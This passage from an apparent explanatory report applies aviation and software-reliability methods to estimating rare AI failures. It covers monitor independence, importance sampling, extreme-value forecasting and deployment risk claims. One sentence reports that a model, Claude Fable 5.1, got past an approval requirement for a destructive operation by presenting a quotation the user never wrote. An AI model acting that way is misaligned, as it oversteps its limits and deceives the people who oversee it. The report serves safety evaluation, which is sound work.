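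The FAA allows narrow exceptions. A manufacturer doesn't have to consider a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it can't use a probability calculation to make that case.

Several failures count as a single failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if 1% of each computer's failures come from a common cause that stops both, such as a shared power supply, the chance is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. If losing both computers would be catastrophic, this design would violate the single-failure rule even if the common cause were far rarer.

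The FAA lists many possible common causes, including fires, leaking fluids, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. To find them, manufacturers check whether nearby equipment could be damaged together, study outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for errors that could affect supposedly independent parts.

### Hidden failures

A backup system can fail without anyone noticing until the main system also fails. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or signals it when it occurs. Suppose a latent failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and mechanics check for it every 10,000 hours. Suppose also that a second failure, with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, causes a catastrophe if the latent one is already present.

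1. Just after a check, the hidden fault is absent. Just before the next one, the chance that it is present is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.
2. The chance rises almost steadily in between, so its average is about half the final value, or 5%.
3. The average probability of a catastrophe is 5% of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour and meets the limit.
4. On a flight that already carries the hidden fault, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 20 times the average.

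Passengers on about one flight in 20 would thus be a single fault away from a catastrophe, and the average alone would not stop the FAA from certifying the design. In its *System Safety Assessments*, the final rule of August 2024, the FAA therefore added limits on what it calls specific risk, the risk in a particular state of the aircraft. For a catastrophe that takes two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, paragraph (b)(5) requires the manufacturer to show that

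- adding further protection against faults is impractical
- once any one hidden failure is present, the remaining chance of a catastrophe is on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less
- for each active failure, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The following three designs all average 10⁻⁹ per hour. The circular calculates the probability of a hidden fault by multiplying its rate by the time between checks.

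| Design | Probability of hidden fault by the next check | Chance of catastrophe per hour with the hidden fault | Result under the two numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Fails the 1 in 1,000 limit |
| Rare hidden fault, unreliable second part | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | Fails the 10⁻⁵ limit |
| In between | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Passes both |

In the second design, hardly any flights carry the hidden fault, but those that do have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe every hour. One limit restricts how many flights are exposed, and the other restricts how much danger each exposed flight faces. The circular's worked example leaves out the halving in step 2. Doing the same here would double all three averages to 2 × 10⁻⁹, which still meets the main limit because the FAA may accept up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ as being on the order of 10⁻⁹.

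The manufacturer could fix the first design by having mechanics check for the hidden fault every 100 hours instead of every 10,000. A flight with the fault would be as dangerous as before, but only one flight in 2,000 would have it. The average risk would drop to 10⁻¹¹ per hour, so the risk with the fault present would be 2,000 times the average instead of 20 times. A large ratio between the two figures therefore doesn't by itself indicate danger.

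Adding the probabilities prevents a manufacturer from dividing one large risk into many small ones. In the circular's example, an active failure with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is catastrophic in combination with a hidden fault, but would meet the limit by itself. A second active failure, with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, is also catastrophic in combination with the same fault, and together the two exceed the limit.

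The FAA gives the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004 as an example of a catastrophe caused by one hidden failure and one active failure. The FAA later required a third lock on the thrust reverser system, so that the same catastrophe would take three failures instead of two. European regulators had introduced similar limits on hidden failures in 2020, and most manufacturers that sell in both markets were already following them.

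### Failures per demand and per hour

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, uses different measures for systems that act rarely and systems that act often. If a plant needs a safety function no more than once a year, as with an emergency shut-off, the standard uses the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it uses the hourly rate of dangerous failures. The strictest of its four levels requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand or a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

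Failure on demand often comes from hidden faults. For example, nobody knows a shut-off valve is stuck until somebody tests or needs it. If the valve sticks at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, it will fail on about 1 demand in 230 if the plant tests it once a year, and about 1 in 2,700 if the plant tests it monthly.

A monitor that blocks an AI agent's dangerous actions also works on demand. If it misses 1 in 1,000 and the agent attempts one dangerous action a year, one will get through every 1,000 years on average. If the agent attempts one every hour, about nine will get through each year. So a company can't tell how safe the agent is from the miss rate unless it also knows how often the agent attempts dangerous actions.

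### What carries over to AI agents

The single-failure rule is the easiest to apply to agents, because it doesn't need a failure rate. A company can assume that its agent will some day run the most damaging command its permissions allow, and check whether the result would be catastrophic. If the agent can delete both the customer database and the backups, one bad command may destroy all the customer data, but if only a person can delete the backups, losing all of it takes a second failure.

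The company should also count the agent and its monitor as one component unless it can show that they fail independently, which is hard if both are copies from the same training run. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the agent's actions is harmful and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 harmful actions in a standard test. Multiplying these rates gives 1 missed harmful action in 10 million actions. But if the monitor shares the agent's blind spots and misses 1 in 10 of this agent's harmful actions, the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

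Independence matters so much because aircraft engineers usually reach figures like 10⁻⁹ per hour by multiplication. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can measure such a rate by testing one system. Engineers can instead measure two parts that each fail far more often and multiply the results, but only if they have good grounds for treating the failures as independent.

Safety engineering's practice of regularly checking for hidden failures carries over well to AI. If an agent's backup system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of silently breaking each day and the company tests it once a year, it has a 31% chance of being broken by the time of the test. With weekly tests, the chance is 0.7%.

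Human approval of an agent's actions needs checking too. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors, but when a safety case relies on pilots, it expects the manufacturer to verify that they will get a warning, recognise it and be able to respond in time. A company that relies on an employee to approve an agent's commands could check the same three things, for instance by including a harmful command among the requests on a busy afternoon.

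The circular's averages don't apply to deliberate attacks. Its definition of external events includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, and it lists separate industry documents on security. An attacker, unlike lightning, can choose the most vulnerable agent and the input most likely to work. The FAA's treatment of standard icing is a better model for attacks. The company would set the probability that the agent reads a malicious instruction to 1 and test whether the other safeguards limit the damage.

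Learned models also have no ready counterpart to component failure rates. Under the circular, the rate should be constant, measured after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out, and ideally taken from service in similar conditions. A model's failure rate changes with the mix of requests, even though its weights don't wear out, and an update can replace the whole model at once.

Ordinary aircraft software raises some of the same problems. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors. Engineers write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The more severe the effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this process has to be.

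A company can apply development assurance to the ordinary software around an agent, such as the code that enforces its permissions. Applying it to the model is much harder, because developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line and can't trace each requirement to particular weights. An engineer can inspect the code that enforces a $500 payment limit and test it at $499, $500 and $501. Instructing the model not to pay more than $500 doesn't provide that assurance, even if the model has followed the instruction in every test so far.

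## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A model that passes 3,000 safety tests without a failure may still fail about once in 1,000 requests. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests would give a million harmful responses.

### The rule of three

The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

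1. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result has only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a model passes all 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. The probability that this model's rate is below 0.1% also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%. A single failure raises the bound to 0.16%, and two failures raise it to 0.21%. Testers would need three billion trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion.

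The rule also assumes conditions that safety tests often don't meet. The trials have to be a random sample of the requests the service will get, so 3,000 harmless answers about recipes give no bound for questions about medicines. The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers draw ten responses to each of 300 requests, and each request either always produces a failure or never does. Ten responses to a request then carry no more information than one, so n is 300 instead of 3,000 and the bound is 1%.

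The judge also has to catch every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to 0.2%. Finally, the model has to stay the same. If a developer finds a failure, retrains the model and reruns the same 3,000 requests, finding no failures may show only that the training fixed those requests.

### Why testing alone can't support very low rates

Software engineers have long had this problem with flight controls and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to about 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

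Butler and Finelli thought that testing more than ten copies of a system at once would usually be too expensive. Language models are far cheaper to copy, so a developer can run millions of trials in parallel. But each trial needs a realistic request, and the judge that checks the responses has to raise fewer false alarms than there are real failures.

Even if programmers fix faults as they appear, the test still takes too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed a program's faults one by one. The program's failure probability fell from 98% per input in the first version to 0.08% in the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure in a billion hours, even with only one input per minute. Finding the last of these faults would take about 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed.

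Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns from fixing faults in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold, but the total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers need another long run without failures to rule that out. Developers who patch a language model's failures one at a time should expect similar diminishing returns.

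Aircraft engineers avoid impossibly long tests by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts, but testing can't establish that the parts are independent either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three separately written programs vote on each output, so the system fails when at least two are wrong at once. Each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from 0 to about 1%. To show by testing that two of the programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need the same long test they were trying to avoid. They would also need such a test to show that an AI agent and its monitor fail together that rarely.

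### Ten thousand responses to each request

Testers can learn more from each request by estimating its failure probability instead of recording a single pass or fail. Angell and colleagues did this for five small open models, using the 313 harmful requests described earlier, without jailbreaks.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt | Within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
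| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models chose words at random only in the 10,000 attempts, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole difference between the columns.

The order of the models also reversed. Llama-3.1-8B at first responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 responses per request. As in the SABER comparisons of attacks, a safety ranking can therefore depend on how persistent the users are.

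The judge's false alarms add up over so many responses, but they probably don't explain most of these figures. For 82% of the requests, the same judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 responses, so it probably wrongly flags no more than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's responses. At that rate, false alarms could explain at most 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. The rest is probably real, unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's responses.

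### Importance sampling

This experiment took more than 15 million responses. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws responses from a version of the model altered to give harmful responses more often, then corrects for the alteration.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives response x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The request-level failure probability is

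p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The second sum is an average over the altered version's responses. Testers can therefore draw k responses x₁, …, xₖ from that version and calculate

estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered version gives it once in five. Each harmful response from the altered version then counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. In 500 responses from the altered version, the harmful one will appear about 100 times, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. If testers instead took 500 responses from the original model, they would have a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful one.

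The method can go wrong when the altered version is much less likely than the original to fail in a particular way. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful response 3 times in 10,000, but the altered version gives it only once in 100,000. The true failure probability is then 0.0004. In 99.5% of tests with 500 responses, the second response won't appear and the estimate will stay near 0.0001, a quarter of the true value. In the remaining tests the estimate will be far too high, so the average across tests is still correct.

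An altered version therefore has to be harmful often enough to reduce the number of samples needed, but still resemble the original. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to look for a version that balanced the two, then used that version for all the requests. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. 500 responses were enough to estimate failure probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. In those tests, the reduction in responses was greatest for the rarest behaviour.

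The comparison left out requests that produced no harm in 10,000 plain samples, so it doesn't check estimates far below 1 in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

Pernice and Aranguri report a larger saving in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They blend a model with a less safe version of it in different proportions, measure the failure rates of blends that fail often, and extrapolate to the original model. If a blend with 60% of the original fails 10% of the time and one with 80% fails 1% of the time, extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives a failure rate of 0.1% for the original.

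On the small model Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling to tell which apparently safe requests would fail at least once in 100,000 attempts. It also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri used the less safe model as it was, without searching for a good compromise as Angell and colleagues had. They tested how well the method sorts requests, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately. The straight line is also only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models.

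Other methods can study much rarer outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used 8 million generated texts to study outputs with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. According to Angell and colleagues, the paper's experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they don't show that the method works for harmful responses.

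### Small changes in wording

Rewording a request can greatly change its failure probability. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model, and then estimated the failure probability of every version.

| Model | Original question about spreading xenophobic attitudes | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
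| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |

Someone who repeated the original question to Llama-3.1-8B would need about five million attempts for an even chance of a harmful response, but only three with the most harmful rewording. The original probabilities for Phi-4 and Llama are too low for anyone to have checked them by plain sampling. High probabilities are easier to confirm, and plain sampling did produce harmful responses sooner for the rewordings with the highest estimates. These rewordings are the worst of 25 versions, so a typical one changes the probability less.

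The failure probability of one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the subject. Angell and colleagues suggest using many wordings to predict the risk from new ones. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a failure probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. If 1% of test requests are above τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will be too.

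These predictions were close to the actual results when the researchers used 30% of the rewordings to predict results for the other 70%. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result is good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests but weak evidence about new subjects.

### Forecasting the worst of many requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts what happens when a model gets many more requests of the same kind, whereas SABER forecasts the effect of more attempts at the same requests. The paper combines the failure probabilities of individual requests in three ways. The last two columns of the table show the results for two invented sets of 1,000 requests.

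| Measure | Formula | One request at 20%, 999 at 0.01% | All 1,000 at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | maxᵢ pᵢ | 20% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of requests with pᵢ above a threshold, here 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ) | 27.6% | 63.2% |

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each request once. The second set looks much safer on the first two measures, yet it is more than twice as likely to produce at least one harmful response. A developer who checks only for requests that fail often would miss this.

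Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to forecast these measures for a larger deployment. This branch of statistics deals with maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. The method has five steps.

1. Estimate p for each of m test requests and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, the share of test requests that score at least as high is i/m.
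3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
4. For a deployment with n requests, the worst should lie near the top 1/n of the distribution. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a failure probability p of at least 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has dropped by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight-line trend continues, it drops by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, to 2.25 for 10,000 requests and 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests is therefore forecast to fail with probability 10^(−1.69), or about 2%, although no request in the test failed nearly that often.

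The straight line is an assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maxima of large samples approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution. The fit also depends heavily on which requests are in the test, because it uses only ten points.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 generated requests for each. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence instead of sampling whole responses. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

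| | Extreme-value forecast | Simpler forecast fitted to all test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in worst-query risk, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in aggregate risk, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the study, gives 86%, but that figure is for forecasts extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% that fell outside a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average (taking the mean of the exponents). Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

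A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic, since it sampled whole responses and checked them for useful information. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no test request failed more than half the time but a later request did. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but their experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test.

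### When the forecast is too low

Even a perfect answer to step 4 would usually be lower than the actual worst case, because the worst of n requests exceeds the threshold for the top 1/n with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% for large n. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so their line must often land above that threshold.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain why by splitting the error in the forecast score into parts:

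forecast − actual worst score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder.

The rank term comes from fitting a line to the highest few results of a limited sample. It is positive on average for nearly every practical choice of test size and deployment size, so the method tends to overstate the risk, which is safer than understating it. The curvature term depends on how the true tail bends. It raises the forecast further if very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, and lowers it if they are more common.

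The occupancy term matters when a rare group of high-risk cases is missing from the test but present in deployment. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an agent crosses a small grid, and about 0.15% of the grids are full of traps. A test of 100 grids has an 86% chance of containing no trap-filled grids, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test has none, the forecast extrapolates from easy grids and understates the worst case. A good fit doesn't rule out this error, because the ten highest test results may still lie close to a line.

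In another experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. For one password, the forecast score corresponded to a worst-case leak probability of about 35%, but the actual probability was about 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. They had to restrict the training because models otherwise often became more predictable by becoming less safe. The main language experiment used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers built the rare high-risk groups into both experiments. A developer therefore can't count on the same improvement for a large model with unanticipated failures.

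### A guaranteed lower bound

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a language model fails on a given request. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The method searches for different harmful responses to the request and adds up their probabilities.

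If the search finds three harmful responses with probabilities of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 in ten million, the request's failure probability is at least 4 in ten million, since any other harmful responses would add to that total. Clues from the model's internal activity guide the search. If the clues are bad, the bound is less useful but still correct. A longer search can raise the bound but not lower it.

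For one request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1.0, plain sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful responses, which gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for the failure probability. (For a two-sided interval, the rule of three becomes about 3.7/n.) With the same budget, the search proved that this probability was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. A billion repetitions of the request would therefore produce at least 425 harmful responses on average, and the upper end of the sampling interval corresponds to 52 million.

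The guarantee covers one exact request and one choice of settings. At temperature 0.2, the proven bound for the same request was only 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. The guarantee also assumes that the judge is right, but in three of the experiments the judge only checked for a few listed terms, which can also appear in a harmless response. Most importantly, a lower bound can prove that a model sometimes fails, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound, which in Nazeri and colleagues' work still comes from ordinary sampling.

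### Tails of models that testers can't inspect

Testers of a commercial model often see only its responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduce RARETRAP, a method for this situation. They use it to estimate how often responses become extremely long or repetitive, which wastes computing power. They do not use it to estimate how often responses are harmful.

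1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed random distribution. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens, which the method picks with random numbers and the vocabulary of a small second model.
2. Find the length that only the longest 10% of the responses reach.
3. Vary the prompts behind those responses at random, accepting a change only if the new response also reaches that length, until there are 1,000 cases in the top 10%.
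4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set until at least a tenth of its responses reach the target length. Then multiply the share that does by 0.1 for each round completed.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was 20,000 tokens. The thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and 33.5% of the responses in the last set reached the target. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.034%. It took 3,700 responses, and plain sampling with the same number would have found only about one that long. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate for the same target was 1.3%.

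These percentages depend heavily on the prompt distribution. When the researchers built the prompts from a different second model, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. The chance of an overlong response from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, was 54.5% with one distribution and 0.93% with another. The prompts are also unlike ordinary requests, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. Eshra and colleagues say their figures allow comparisons under a common distribution but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

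In four comparisons, RARETRAP's average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons. A company could use the method to compare two models on the same set of strange prompts, but it couldn't use the result to budget for its customers' long responses.

### Failures outside the distribution

All these methods estimate failures within a stated distribution. Importance sampling covers the responses to a fixed request, while Jones and colleagues forecast failures over more requests from the same source as the test. They didn't study changes in that source, and they note that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model.

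Suppose one unusual phrasing always gets a harmful response but appears in only one in a billion ordinary requests. It adds 10⁻⁹ to the average failure rate, and a random test of 3,000 requests has a 0.0003% chance of including it. It would almost certainly not affect the accuracy of a forecast for the next 100,000 ordinary requests. But an adaptive attacker doesn't pick requests at random from ordinary use. Once the attacker finds the phrasing, they can get a harmful response every time they use it, and none of these methods puts a lower bound on how long the attacker will take to find it.

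## Matching the claim to the deployment risk

A phrasing that appears in one in a billion ordinary requests hardly matters to a shop whose chatbot sometimes misquotes its opening hours. For a developer worried about help with weapons, it may matter more than all other requests together. The shop and the developer need different figures about the same model, and five questions about each axis help to choose them:

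- Can the developer fix the value before release and test it?
- Does chance choose the value, or does an opponent?
- Do harms add up, or is one enough?
- How many draws will deployment make? (A draw is one value that comes up in use, such as one request or one episode.)
- Do failures share a cause?

### From answers to aggregations

If the developer can fix the value on an axis, as when a company tests and ships a single checkpoint, the claim doesn't need an average or a maximum over that axis. The result holds only while the value stays fixed, and a company that lets customers rewrite the standing instructions hasn't fixed the environment.

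If an opponent chooses the value, a safety claim should use the maximum loss over the values the opponent can reach. If value x has frequency w(x) and causes a mean loss of L(x), the expected loss is Σ w(x) L(x). This can't exceed the largest L(x), and equals it when every draw is the worst value. Testers set the frequencies in a test, but after release an opponent sets them and will put all the weight on the worst value they can find. The claim therefore has to state what the opponent can reach, for example with 100 hours of work.

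Most services have ordinary users as well as opponents. If a share ε of requests comes from opponents, the expected loss per request is

(1 − ε) × mean + ε × maximum.

Suppose ordinary requests cause a mean loss of 0.01, the worst request causes a loss of 1,000, and one request in 10,000 comes from an opponent who knows the worst request and uses it. The expected loss per request is then 0.11, and opponents account for 91% of it.

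The mean is suitable when the value is drawn at random and harms add up. Harms add up when two small ones are about as bad as one of twice the size, as with refunds for wrong prices. The expected total harm over N draws is then N times the mean, even if the draws aren't independent.

If a single failure would be disastrous, the claim should give the chance of at least one failure over the whole deployment. With N draws and a failure probability of p per draw, that chance is at most N times p, so keeping p below δ/N keeps it below a tolerance of δ. A company that accepts a 1% chance of disaster over 10 million draws needs a p of at most one in a billion, while for 100 draws 1 in 10,000 would be enough. The limit on p gets stricter with every additional draw, whereas when harms add up, the acceptable mean harm per use can stay the same because more use also brings more benefit.

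A shared cause makes the total harder to predict even if the mean stays the same. Suppose 1,000 companies use copies of an agent, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing its data. The expected number of losses is one per year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more losses in a year is about 1 in 10 million. If they all come from one faulty update, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 companies lose their data together. An insurer that could easily pay for one loss a year might not survive 1,000 at once. When failures share a cause, the claim should treat that cause as one event and give its probability and the total loss if it occurs.

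### Four deployments

The table applies these rules to four risks. Each column describes a claim about a finished product.

| Axis | Factual errors in a shop's chatbot | Help with a mass-casualty weapon | Agent that can delete a company's data | Advice to people in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Mean cost, weighted by real questions | Maximum over dangerous requests and their rewordings | Mean over the company's tasks | Mean within each type of crisis, then the worst type |
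| Attempt | Mean over single answers | At least one success within the attacker's budget | At least one deletion, counting automatic retries | At least one harmful response in a realistic number of repeats |
| User | Mean over customers | Maximum over the attackers in the threat model | Maximum over the permissions that staff hold | CVaR over people in crisis |
| Environment | Fixed: the shop's own instructions and documents | Maximum over all products that offer the model | Maximum over the commands the agent can run, with a malicious instruction present | Each product separately, then the worst |
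| Training run | Fixed: the shipped checkpoint | Fixed: the shipped checkpoint | Fixed: the shipped checkpoint, with any monitor from the same run failing too | Fixed: the shipped checkpoint |
| Episode | Expected total per month | At least one success while the model is available | At least one permanent loss in the service life | At least one seriously harmful conversation per person per month |

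Suppose the shop's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month and gets 2% of them wrong. If a wrong answer costs $4 on average, errors cost the shop $4,000 a month, which it can compare with what the chatbot saves. A wrong answer about whether a cake contains nuts doesn't belong in this sum, because a refund can't make up for an allergic reaction. The shop should assess the risk from allergy questions separately, or pass them to a person.

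When the shop chooses a model, it should also weigh errors by how much harm they do instead of just counting them. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and another gets 78 right and 18 wrong. Both score 60 if each wrong answer cancels one right answer, but if each cancels three, the first scores 40 and the second 24.

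When the risk is that a model helps someone build a weapon, the number of harmless conversations is irrelevant. Suppose five groups a year have everything they need except a model's help, and each has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% in a year and 64% in ten years. Nobody knows the real number of such groups, so the developer should publish how much effort a successful attack takes and state separately how many attackers it assumes. The claim should also cover the worst case across environments, because attackers can choose the product with the weakest safeguards.

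The company partly controls whether one wrong deletion causes a disaster. If the agent can't touch the nightly backups, a wrong deletion may lead to a few hours of restoring files and repeating work. Such harms add up, so the mean becomes a suitable figure. Protecting the backups will usually be easier than showing that the agent makes an unrecoverable mistake less than once in a billion actions.

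The protection has to be outside the agent's control. Claude Fable 5.1 got round restrictions in rare cases during internal use at Anthropic. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied as approval a quotation the user had never written.

A model's safety in a crisis can differ greatly between single messages and longer conversations. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer test conversations, give or take 14 points. With the safety instructions on claude.ai, the figures were 100% and 94%.

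Longer exposure doesn't explain most of this gap. If every message independently had a 0.7% chance of a harmful response, a ten-message conversation would go wrong 6.8% of the time, not 40%. The conversations have their own grading rules and a simulated user whose tactics test the model over several turns, so the two tests measure different things. A developer who builds a support app without comparable instructions should give more weight to the 60%, because people in crisis rarely send only one message. The table uses CVaR over people because a few people may receive most of the harmful responses.

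### "Can" and "will not"

One success is enough to show that a system can do something, but a claim that it will not do something covers every case within the stated scope, so a single counterexample refutes it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) contrasts most AI research, which demonstrates abilities, with safety research in this way, because safety research has to provide evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent.

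In AISI's tests, which Anthropic published with the model, Claude Mythos 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. The model didn't complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, but AISI reasonably drew no strong conclusion from that failure. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had completed the same industrial attack in three of ten attempts.

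A success also has to occur in the setting that the claim is about. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two simulated influence campaigns. Anthropic still called the evidence inconclusive on whether the model had reached the company's higher risk level for manipulation, partly because that level depends on effects on real people and the test used simulated ones.

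Like a safety claim, a claim that a model cannot do something has to hold in every case. "The model cannot design a new weapon" covers every way of asking and every tool someone might give the model. To support it, testers have to show that they tried hard to get the model to succeed. One convincing design would be enough to show that the model can do it.

### The dispute over worst cases

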